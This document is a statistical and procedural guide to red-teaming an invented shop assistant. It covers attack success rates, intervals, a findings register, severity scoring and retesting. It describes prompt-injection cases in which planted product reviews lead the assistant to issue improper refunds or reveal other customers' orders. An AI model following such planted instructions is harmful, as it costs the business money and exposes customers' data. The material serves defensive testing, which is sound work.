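Repeated attempts raised the success rate in every row, but by less than they would have if every goal were equally easy to reach. Suppose one goal is reached in 60% of attempts and another is never reached. The average success rate per attempt is 30%. If both goals had a 30% chance on each attempt, ten attempts per goal would reach 97% of goals on average. With the actual odds, ten attempts will almost certainly reach the first goal but never the second, so the per-goal rate is about 50%.

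### Round 1 of the shop assistant

The 40 attacks in the shop's replay set include just one prompt injection goal, the code word, so the per-goal rate for prompt injection could only be 0% or 100%. The shop therefore adds 20 prompt injection goals before round 1 and will run them unchanged in every round, with ten attempts at each in addition to the 800 replay attempts. Each goal is to make the assistant obey a different kind of harmless instruction in a planted review, such as ending the reply with a certain sentence or answering in another language. Each goal has its own review, and the testers ask questions for which the search reliably returns that review.

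The results of round 1 are invented, like the shop:

| Successes in ten attempts | Number of goals | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 60 |

For LLM01:2026, the per-attempt ASR is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The per-goal ASR at 10 is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

If every attempt at every goal had a 30% chance of success, the team would have a 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, chance of reaching a given goal in ten attempts. It would expect to reach 19 or 20 goals, and would miss six or more by chance less than once in 50,000 rounds, so the goals clearly differ in difficulty. The assistant probably handles some kinds of instruction well and others badly, and the defenders should look at what the three goals with eight or nine successes have in common.

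The same data give the per-goal rate for any *k* up to ten, which is useful for comparison with a team that used fewer attempts. Take a goal with *s* successes in *m* attempts. The chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include a success is

1 − C(*m* − *s*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. For a goal with one success in ten, five attempts picked at random will include that success half the time. Averaging over all 20 goals gives the middle column below.

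| *k* | Per-goal ASR in round 1 | If every goal had a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |
| 5 | 59% | 83% |
| 10 | 70% | 97% |

We can calculate the attack success rate only for up to ten attempts per goal. A goal that was never achieved in ten attempts might well be achieved on the 30th, but we can't tell from these data.

Testers on a tight budget may want the script to move to the next goal as soon as it reaches one. With these results, it would need about 100 attempts on average instead of 200 and would still reach 14 goals. But dividing 14 successes by 100 attempts gives 14%, less than half the real per-attempt rate, because the script would spend most of its attempts on the goals that are hardest to reach. A team that stops early should publish only the per-goal rate.

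### How uncertain the rates are

Another 20 goals of the same general kind would have given somewhat different results. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated exercises. For a share such as 14 out of 20, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of trials and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

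For 14 out of 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For 0 out of 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed.

Percentages printed without counts can hide how few goals a test contained. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on the model while it operated a computer succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5 uses 14 computer-use scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, which overlap substantially.

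For the per-attempt rate, entering 60 out of 200 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 24% to 37%, which is too narrow. The formula assumes 200 independent trials, but ten attempts at the same goal tend to have the same result. After nine successes at a goal, the tenth attempt is likely to succeed too, so it adds little information. In an extreme case, Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

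The within-goal correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is zero if attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals, and one if each goal always works or always fails. With *G* goals and *m* attempts at each, the team can estimate it from two quantities:

- *B*, the variation between goals, is *m* times the sum of the squared differences between each goal's rate and the overall rate, divided by *G* − 1.
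- *W*, the variation within goals, is *m* times the sum of *r*(1 − *r*) over all goals, where *r* is a goal's own rate, divided by *G*(*m* − 1).

The estimate is *ρ* = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*). In round 1, *B* is 0.99 and *W* is 0.13, so *ρ* is 0.4. The number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is

effective attempts = all attempts / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For round 1, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 43. Using 43 instead of 200 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 18% to 45%.

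Adding attempts at the same goals would barely help. With 100 attempts at each of the 20 goals, the team's 2,000 attempts would be equivalent to only about 49 independent ones. The original 200 attempts, spread over 40 goals with five at each, would be equivalent to about 77. Ten attempts per goal are still worthwhile if the shop wants to know what a persistent attacker could do, but a team that cares mainly about the per-attempt rate would do better to write more goals.

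An estimate of *ρ* from 20 goals is rough. Resampling by goal avoids it:

1. List the 20 goals, each with its ten results.
2. Draw 20 goals from the list at random, allowing the same goal to come up more than once.
3. Calculate the per-attempt ASR for the goals drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten thousand times and sort the rates.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

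One draw might include a goal with nine successes three times and give a rate of 40%, while another might include ten of the goals that never succeeded and give 18%. For round 1, the interval is about 17% to 44%, close to the one calculated from the effective number of attempts. Drawing single attempts instead of whole goals would again give 24% to 37%, which is too narrow.

The wide interval is the better one to report, because a reader who sees "prompt injection: 30%" will take it as a statement about prompt injection in general. The narrow interval, about 25% to 35%, is reasonable if the shop cares only about these 20 goals and wants to know how much the rate would change if it ran them again on the same version, since only the model's randomness matters then. Both intervals allow only for chance, and not for mistakes by the judge or the possibility that the testers picked unusually easy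 goals.

Resampling fails when nothing succeeds, because every draw then gives 0%. For zero successes in *n* independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When all *n* attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For 20 attempts the limit is about 14%, so an attack that failed all 20 times might still work one time in eight. Six goals were never reached in round 1, but each had only ten attempts, so the limit for each is 26%.

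Correlation between attempts also raises the upper limit. The replay set has eight attacks on other customers' orders, with 20 attempts each. If all 160 attempts fail and are independent, the upper limit is 1.9%. If each attack either always works or always fails, the team has only eight separate results, and the limit is 31%. The team can't tell from zero successes which assumption is closer to the truth, so it should also read the access check in the code.

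### Which rate to use

The per-attempt ASR measures the chance that someone who picks one of the 20 goals at random and tries it once will succeed, which is about 30% here. It also helps estimate how many people an attack will affect. If 1,000 customers ask questions that bring up planted reviews like these, the assistant will follow the attacker's instructions in about 300 conversations.

The per-goal ASR at *k* is the appropriate measure when an attacker wants one particular outcome and can keep trying. CAISI recommends measuring repeated attempts wherever an attacker can make them with little effort. The shop should choose *k* to match the number of attempts its live site allows. If a customer can send 60 messages an hour, *k* = 10 represents only ten minutes' work, so 70% is likely to understate the risk. With a planted review, the attacker doesn't need to repeat the attack, because each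 customer who asks about the product triggers another attempt.

An attacker who would accept any of the 20 goals has a higher chance of success than either rate, because he only has to find one of the easy ones. Attempts at the two easiest goals succeeded nine times out of ten. That 90% is probably a little too high, since the team picked those two out of 20 after seeing the results.

When *k* is very large, the per-goal rate no longer distinguishes between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Participants broke every model at least once, so all 13 scored 100% by that measure, although the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

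The share of successful attempts and the share of scenarios broken can move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 40 coding scenarios with and without probes, which check incoming text for planted instructions. With the probes on, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from eight to 11. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but a vendor or a critic could still truthfully quote whichever one suited them.

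Neither rate is the probability that someone will break into the live shop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figure of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an average over attempts in OpenAI's own tests. The chance of a real breach also depends on how many people attack, how often, and whether anyone notices.

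### What each line of the category table needs

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because test conditions vary and often go unreported. VentureBeat compares a robustness score of 0.963 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where higher is better, with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5% of attempts in 129 browser environments, where lower is better. Subtracting OpenAI's score from one gives 3.7%, but this still isn't comparable with 31.5% because OpenAI tested known attacks, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model.

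Rates also depend on who wrote the attacks. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the simulated office. Red-teamers also developed new attacks for that model on some tasks and tried them on others, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

Attempts that never reach the model can also cause confusion. For an earlier browser test, Anthropic calculated the rate as a percentage of the attacks "encountered" by each model, which presumably leaves out attempts where the model never opened the page containing the attack. The shop could similarly count only conversations in which the search returned the planted review. For the review that the search returned one time in ten, the reported rate would then be 30% instead of 3%. Both rates are useful, as long as the reader knows which one is in the table.

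The shop's entry for prompt injection contains the following:

| Item | Entry for round 1 |
|---|---|
| Category | LLM01:2026 Prompt injection |
| What the team tested | 20 goals, one planted review for each |
| Attempts | 200, ten per goal, each from a fresh session; none excluded |
| Per-attempt ASR | 60 of 200, 30% (17% to 44%, resampling by goal) |
| Per-goal ASR at 10 | 14 of 20, 70% (48% to 85%, Wilson) |
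| Denominator | Conversations in which the search returned the review |
| Attacks | Written by testers who knew the system prompt; fixed before round 1 |
| Defences | All filters on, request limits off |
| Judge | A script, with a person reading every reply it counted as a success; no further correction |
| Not tested | Instructions in the chat box, delivery notes or account names |

This is too much for one row of a slide, so a shorter version can keep the category, both rates with their counts and intervals, and *k*, and put the rest in a note underneath. Most of the other categories in the replay set have only one goal, which several attacks target. For these, the shop gives the per-attempt rate, whether anyone reached the goal, and how many of the attacks reached it, and the team resamples by attack instead of by goal.

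Even complete entries don't make categories comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. If the rate is 30% for prompt injection and 2% for disclosure, the assistant may be worse at resisting injection, or the testers may have written easier injections. There is no standard way to match the difficulty of attacks across categories.

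### Combining the categories

Managers often ask for a single overall rate. The simplest is the unweighted average of the category rates. It needs no extra data, but it counts a trivial category as much as a disastrous one, and it can change if the team splits a category in two.

Exposure-based weighting gives each category a weight equal to its share of the attacks on the live application. Chouldechova and colleagues consider comparisons between categories reasonable when the test prompts follow the pattern of real use. Under the same condition, the weighted average estimates the share of real attacks that succeed, provided the test attacks within each category also resemble the real ones. A shop has no data on real attacks before it launches, and afterwards attacks that nobody recognised will be missing from its logs. Attackers also move towards whatever works, so the weights will change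 once they find a weakness.

Suppose two versions of the assistant have these per-attempt rates, and that 80% of real attacks aim at a false promise about returns, with the rest split equally between the other two categories:

| Category | Share of real attacks | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt injection (harmless instructions) | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure (other customers' orders) | 10% | 2% | 20% |
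| LLM07:2026 Misinformation (return period) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Equal weights | | 14% | 14% |
| Exposure-based weights | | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The two versions appear equally safe under both methods, although version B reveals strangers' orders ten times as often. Weighting by severity would give them different scores, but the scores would depend on how many times obeying a harmless instruction the shop considers as bad as leaking one address. That is a business judgement, and the people who should be debating it can't see it in a single figure.

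An average can also hide differences between goals within a category. CAISI's 57% average covered five planted tasks. The malicious script often ran and could have led to further attacks, while the mass theft of files rarely worked but would have been far worse than a harmless email. The shop therefore publishes no overall ASR. It lists the categories separately, gives a separate rate for any goal whose success would be serious on its own, and leaves untested categories out of every average.

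## Recording findings and retesting fixes

After each round, the team sorts the successful attempts into findings so that the defenders know what to repair, since success rates only show how often attacks work. The team gives each finding an owner and later checks whether the repair worked.

### From successful attempts to findings

In round 1, the ten refund attacks in the shop's replay set produce 18 improper refunds in 200 attempts. All 18 come from five attacks, three planted in product reviews and two typed into the chat. The team groups these successes by root cause, the fault whose repair would have prevented them. If it recorded a separate finding for each attack, several developers might repair the same fault.

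To find the root cause, a tester starts at the harm and reads the log backwards. In 14 cases, the payment company's test records show a refund for an order outside the shop's 30-day return period. The model requested the refund because a review or the customer told it to, and the server paid because the refund tool checks who owns the order but leaves the model to check the return period. In the other four cases, the order was recent, but the tool paid back more than the customer had spent because it compares the refund with the list price and ignores discounts. The 18 successes have two root causes, so the tester records them as two findings.

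The tester then checks the diagnosis without the model. OWASP recommends sending hand-made tool requests directly to the layer that checks permissions, because an injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt. The tester sends a request to refund a 74-day-old order. If the tool issues the refund, that single request confirms the fault. Otherwise, the original refund went through some other way, and the tester has to keep looking for the cause.

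The component where the damage appears is often not the one that failed. Nastaj tested a chatbot that searched the internet and listed its sources under each answer. His test scripts ran in the browser because the application displayed the titles and descriptions of the cited web pages, which contained the scripts, without making them safe. The problem looked like a failure to clean the model's output. Rewriting the system prompt would not have fixed it.

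Next, a second tester reproduces the attack from the written steps alone. OWASP asks for both the steps and the observed reproduction rate, since a single pass or fail means little for a model. The rate should come from new attempts, since the team chose this attack because it had already succeeded. If the attack never works again but there is proof in the log that a stranger's order leaked, the team keeps the finding in the register. OWASP warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers rarely saw it.

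Finally, the team assigns each finding a category, a severity, an owner and a deadline. The owner should be one named person, because when the whole backend team owns a finding, each member tends to leave it to someone else.

### The findings register

OWASP's red-teaming guide advises recording every weakness and giving clear steps to repair it. This is the shop's complete entry for the refunds outside the return period, as it stands after round 2:

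| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-012 |
| Title | Refund tool pays for orders outside the return period |
| What happens | A product review contains instructions to refund a kettle. When a customer asks about the kettle, the assistant refunds her old order, and she keeps the kettle |
| Who can cause it | Anyone who can post a review, or any logged-in customer through the chat |
| Root cause | The tool checks the order's owner but not its age. Only the system prompt mentions the 30-day limit |
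| Failed component | Refund tool on the shop's server |
| Primary category | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| Secondary tag | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| Evidence | Log numbers and payment records for 14 attempts in round 1, nine through reviews and five through the chat |
| Steps to reproduce | Post the stored review, log in as the test customer with a 74-day-old order, ask the stored question, and check the payment records after two minutes |
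| Reproduction rate | 6 of 30 new attempts (20%); the search returned the review in all 30 |
| Severity | High |
| Reason for severity | Strangers can cause repeated losses, but each loss is limited to the price of one order |
| Owner | The developer responsible for payments |
| Deadline | End of week 5, before round 2 |
| Fix | The tool refuses orders more than 30 days old and sends exceptions to support staff |
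| Retest | The tool paid for an order 30 days old and refused one 31 days old; 29 attempts with the review produced no improper refund |
| Status | Closed |
| History | Open in week 3, fix proposed in week 4, fixed pending retest in week 5, closed by the scorer in week 6 |
| Regression test | Two direct requests to the tool after every code change; 29 attempts with the review before every release |

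A reviewer gains nothing from other customers' refunds unless he wants to hurt the shop. But he can use the same fault to get a refund on his own old order, which is why the entry mentions the chat.

The primary category is Excessive Agency because a check in the refund tool would have prevented the loss even after the model was fooled. The Prompt Injection tag still matters because if six findings in the register have it, the assistant follows instructions in reviews too readily, and the shop may want to change how it presents reviews to the model as well as repair each tool.

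The 2026 list also maps its risks to other frameworks, according to OWASP, including CWE, a public catalogue of types of software flaw, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A company that already sorts its ordinary software flaws by CWE can add a field for the CWE code to its red-team findings.

The register of findings contains instructions for attacking the application, so few people should have access to it. For held-back attacks, the entry gives only the log number and a description of the fault.

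### Why a success rate doesn't measure severity

Sorting findings by success rate can put a harmless attack far above a serious one. Suppose one attack works in 1% of attempts and makes the order lookup return every customer's orders. Another works in 90% of attempts but only reveals that the system prompt tells the assistant to use customers' first names, which does no harm. An attacker who sends 60 messages an hour would expect the first attack to succeed in under two hours, and a single success would expose all the orders.

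The number of findings is no better as a measure. Ten findings about harmless instructions are less serious than one leaked order table. The number also depends on how finely the team divides causes, and an outside firm that charges per finding has a reason to split them up.

Severity can change as the team learns more. When Nastaj first triggered the logistics company's error message, it revealed internal contact details and the address of a password-protected system. He did not consider this leak critical. He then found other clients' identifiers in the website's code, and when he used one in the same request, he got the secret key to the connected AI service. A team that had marked the first error "low" and moved on would have missed the key, so it makes sense to spend an hour investigating what a minor finding might lead to before settling its severity.

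### Ways of scoring severity

The simplest method is a written scale based on consequences. The shop uses four levels:

- Critical: an attacker can collect many customers' data or cause losses the shop couldn't absorb.
- High: an attacker can see one customer's data or cause repeated smaller losses.
- Medium: the assistant misleads customers, or serious harm needs several unlikely conditions.
- Low: the attack reveals or changes something of little value.

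OWASP's testing advice suggests four further questions about a model that can act: how much it can do without approval, whether the effect lasts between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The last question matters most for this shop, because staff can delete a bad review but can't recall an email.

The shop records the success rate in a separate field and uses it to order findings within a level. Likelihood also depends on access. OWASP advises assuming that attackers already know an attack, so one they can type straight into the application is likely. A planted review is less likely because the attacker must also get it into the shop's data unnoticed. An alert can reduce the severity only if someone can respond before the damage is done.

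Many companies score ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack requires, and whether another person has to do something. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is rated separately for the vulnerable system and for other systems connected to it. CVSS has no field for a success rate or money lost.

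The easiest way to exploit F-012 is through the chat as a logged-in customer. The effect on integrity is small and there is none on confidentiality or availability, so the CVSS score is 5.3, or medium. One of OWASP's worked examples, an application that fails to record some of its actions, has the same ratings and score, although a shopkeeper would probably not consider missing logs and missing money equally bad.

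OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the model can do. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion described the system as early-stage and still at version 0.8.

An assessor gives each of ten factors a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. Two formulas follow:

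uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, such as a successful red-team attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

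The shop assistant gets 1 each for autonomy and language, because customers' text can lead directly to a refund without anyone's approval. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other three, for a total of 4.5. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 2.1, so the score for F-012 rises from 5.3 to 7.4, which is high.

A large uplift suggests where to look for a fix. In OWASP's clearest example, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goal over many conversations. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS. OWASP concludes that the owner should limit the assistant's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. The same reasoning favours limiting the shop's refund tool over trying to make the model immune to attacks in reviews.

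The inputs leave a lot of room for judgement, though. If another assessor gave the shop assistant 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for opacity, F-012 would score 6.9 and drop to medium. Counting the output filter as partial mitigation would lower the original 7.4 to 6.1. OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and expects to adjust it as companies report results.

AIVSS also pushes scores together near the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low under CVSS, while seven are critical and three high under AIVSS. The examples cover severe risks, so high scores are expected, but a team with ten urgent findings still has to decide which to repair first. If the shop used the same 4.5 for every finding, even a flaw with no impact and a CVSS score of 0 would score 4.4, or medium. OWASP partly avoids this in its examples by scoring some factors 0 when they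 don't matter to the attack.

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as going from 9 to 10. It advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as different because they fall in different severity bands. The cutoffs between bands are no more precise than the scores, so someone should review findings near a cutoff by hand.

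| Method | Based on | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's four levels | Consequences for this business | Deciding what to repair first | Other companies define the levels differently |
| CVSS 4.0 | Access needed and technical damage | Comparison with ordinary software flaws | Doesn't consider money or success rates |
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS plus ten properties of the AI system | Applications whose model takes actions | Depends on many judgements and tends to give high scores |

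The shop uses its own severity levels to set deadlines and decide whether to launch. It would add a CVSS or AIVSS score if a customer or auditor asked for one.

### Status and closing

Each finding has one of six statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The team has confirmed the weakness | Scorer |
| Fix proposed | The owner has described a repair | Owner |
| Fixed pending retest | The repair is running on the test copy | Owner |
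| Closed | The repair passed the retest | Scorer |
| Risk accepted | The shop has decided to live with the weakness | A named manager |
| Reopened | The weakness came back, or the repair missed part of it | Scorer |

A finding usually moves from open to closed, but it returns to open if the fix fails a retest. If the fault reappears after closure, the scorer reopens the old entry and keeps its original date, because a new entry would make an old problem look recent.

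A manager who accepts a risk gives a reason and a date for reviewing the decision. When deciding whether to launch, the shop still counts accepted high and critical findings as open. Otherwise it could meet its exit criterion on the last day by accepting all the remaining findings.

The developer who wrote the repair can't close the finding. The scorer closes it when four conditions hold:

1. The failed component now behaves correctly when tested directly, if direct testing is possible.
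2. The stored attacks produce no success in a number of retries chosen beforehand.
3. Ordinary requests that the repair might have broken still work.
4. The team has added a regression test.

For F-012, the third condition means that a customer with a faulty kettle and a ten-day-old order still gets her refund. A repair that refused every refund would satisfy the second condition, because no attack could succeed, but it would fail the third.

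### How many clean retries are enough

If an attack still succeeds with probability *p*, *n* independent retries will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number. After that many clean retries, the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below *p*.

| Success rate to rule out | Clean retries needed |
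|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The team should choose *p* based on the harm and the original success rate. An attack that worked 1% of the time before the repair has a 75% chance of failing all 29 retries even if the repair does nothing. The team needs at least 299 retries to bring that chance below 5%.

The finding stays open if the attack succeeds on any retry. The team can't keep running sets of 29 retries until one is clean, because an attack that still works 10% of the time has about a 21% chance of producing at least one clean set in five. If the judge detects only 75% of successes, ruling out a 10% rate takes 39 clean retries instead of 29.

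A retest covers only the attacks that the team retries. Even if one planted review fails 299 times, a review with different wording could still work every time. More retries of the same review wouldn't reveal this, so the team should retry every stored attack that used the fault and add a few new variations.

A repair in ordinary code is easier to verify. The tester asks the refund tool to refund orders 30 and 31 days old and reads the few lines of code that check an order's age. That code will give the same answer however an attacker words his review. She also has to make sure that nothing can bypass the check, such as an older version of the tool or a separate function that issues vouchers. The 29 attempts with the review are then mainly a check that the application uses the repaired tool.

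Deleting the malicious review does not fix the vulnerability, because anyone can post another. If the shop does delete it in an emergency, OWASP recommends checking that it is also gone from the search index and any cache. Otherwise the assistant may keep reading a review that no longer appears on the website.

### Turning closed findings into regression tests

A closed fault can return when someone rewrites the system prompt, replaces a tool or moves to a new model, so the team turns each closed finding into a regression test.

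Tests of ordinary code can run after every change and block the release if they fail. For F-012, the test requests the two refunds and checks that the tool pays one and refuses the other. It takes seconds and costs almost nothing to run.

Tests that involve the model need more attempts and a rule for handling occasional successes. Suppose the shop tolerates false promises about returns in 1% of attempts and runs 20 attempts every night. An assistant that fails at exactly that rate will make at least one false promise on about 18% of nights. If each one blocked a release, the developers would soon start ignoring the test, so a single false promise should trigger a longer run instead. The shop tolerates no leaked orders or improper refunds, so one confirmed success of either kind reopens the finding.

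A regression test can also pass because it has stopped working. If someone clears the planted review from the test store, the attack will fail every night whether or not the fix works. The program should check that the search returned the review before it counts an attempt. Running each new test once against the version saved before the repair also helps, since the test should detect the fault there.

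OWASP recommends rerunning security tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. The shop adds a weekly run because its provider can make changes without a release. It leaves these results out of the attack success rates because the defenders can read the regression tests and will make sure the application passes them.

### Putting findings beside success rates

The shop's report for round 2 starts with the open critical and high findings and a list of what the team didn't test. The success rates come next, beside the number of open findings and how long they have been open. The full register entries and test conditions follow for the people who have to act on them. This is part of the combined table at the end of week 6:

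| Category | Successful replay attempts | Open 14 days or less | Open longer | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive information disclosure | 0 of 160 (0%) | 1 critical | 0 | 0 |
| LLM03:2026 Excessive agency | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 medium | 1 high | 0 |
| LLM04:2026 Supply chain | Not tested | 0 | 1 medium | 0 |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 | 1 medium | 0 |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden context exposure | 33 of 60 (55%) | 0 | 0 | 1 low |

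In the excessive agency row, the success rate has fallen from 9% to 2% since round 1, while the number of open findings has risen from two to four. The rate fell because the fix for F-012 stopped the 14 refunds outside the return period. The four attacks that still succeed exploit the discount fault, which its owner hasn't repaired. The number of open findings rose because the attackers found three more faults using new attacks, which aren't in the replay set and so don't affect its success rate.

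Hidden context exposure has the highest success rate but no open findings. The attacks still extract the refund rules more than half the time, but the manager has accepted this, partly because the refund tool now enforces the return period in code. The supply chain finding has no success rate because it came from an inspection rather than attack attempts. The inspection found a software library that didn't match its supplier's published version.

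The disclosure row has a success rate of 0% but contains the only critical finding. A fresh attack made the chat fail, and the error message contained the last order the server had looked up, whichever customer it belonged to. The eight replay attacks on customers' orders missed this because none of them tries to cause an error. This finding should stop the launch, but a manager who sorted the table by success rate would see its row at the bottom.

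## Comparing one round with the next

In week 6, the shop reruns its attacks against the repaired assistant. The share of the 20 prompt injection goals reached at least once in ten attempts falls from 70% in round 1 to 25% in round 2. Better defences could explain the fall, but so could chance or a change in how the team ran or scored the tests.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and they must measure those quantities validly. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If one figure is the share of patients alive after three years and the other is the share alive after two, adding more patients won't make the comparison fair.

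Success rates from different sources often fail this test. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it gets past the defence and reaches the model. By that definition, a planted review that the shop's filter lets through would count as a success even if the model ignored it. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may confuse different notions of a system's performance.

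Following the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee valid measurement, because the judge may make different mistakes on the old and new replies. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a benchmark in which measured success rates fell as the tested models wrote longer replies, and they suspect that the judge's errors varied with length.

For the 20 prompt injection goals, the two conditions become six checks:

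| Check | Rounds 1 and 2 | What a difference could do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The same 20 harmless instructions | Easier goals would raise the rate whatever the defences do |
| Attempts per goal | Ten, each from a fresh session | With five attempts, round 1 would have shown 59% instead of 70% |
| Attacker knowledge | Testers who knew the round 1 system prompt wrote the attacks, and nobody has changed them | Attacks rewritten for the new prompt would probably succeed more often |
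| Denominator | Conversations in which the search returned the planted review | Counting every conversation would lower the rate |
| OWASP edition | 2026 | A wider category would bring in different goals |
| Judge | The same script and the same human reader, with a new check of their errors | A judge that misses more successes makes the assistant look safer |

The script could also count behaviour that the planted review didn't cause as a success. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that detect prompt injection, also ran its target models on the same documents without the planted instructions and subtracted the rate at which the targeted behaviour still appeared. The shop needs a similar run without the planted review in each round. If the new system prompt makes the assistant thank every customer, an attack meant to make it end with a thank-you will seem to succeed every time.

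A team can sometimes correct for a mismatch afterwards, such as a different number of attempts per goal, but Chouldechova and colleagues say this is often impossible without very detailed logs.

The goals also have to be things the owner wants to prevent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. Complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A falling success rate on requests like these could mean that the model had started refusing legitimate questions.

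### The same goals in both rounds

Both rounds use the same goals, so the shop can compare the results goal by goal. A goal "holds" in a round if all ten attempts at it fail.

| | Holds in round 2 | Reached in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached in round 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Held in round 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Nine goals had the same result in both rounds. Of the 11 that changed, ten improved and one got worse. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the fixes had made no difference. Some results would still change by luck, since an attacker with a 10% chance of reaching a goal on each attempt will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. But each change would be as likely to be for the worse as for the better.

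The chance of at most one tail in 11 tosses is (1 + 11) / 2^11, or 12 in 2,048. Doubling this, because the shop would have been equally interested in a split of one and ten, gives a p-value of about 0.012. In general, with *n* changed goals, of which the smaller group has *b*,

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *b*)] / 2^*n*

If the two groups are equal, *p* is 1. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. The fall from 70% to 25% is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the shop can't tell from the p-value whether its own fixes or a model update caused it.

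Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of McNemar's test and found that the exact version raised false alarms much less often than the permitted 5%, which also makes it miss real changes. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. For the shop, that lowers *p* from 0.012 to about 0.006. The mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, but the rate stayed below that in all 9,595 scenarios they tried.

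The choice between the exact test and the mid-p test sometimes changes whether a result is statistically significant. In one example, doctors tested 21 children for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven children developed it and one recovered. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is significant at the usual 0.05 level. A team should choose one test before it sees the results.

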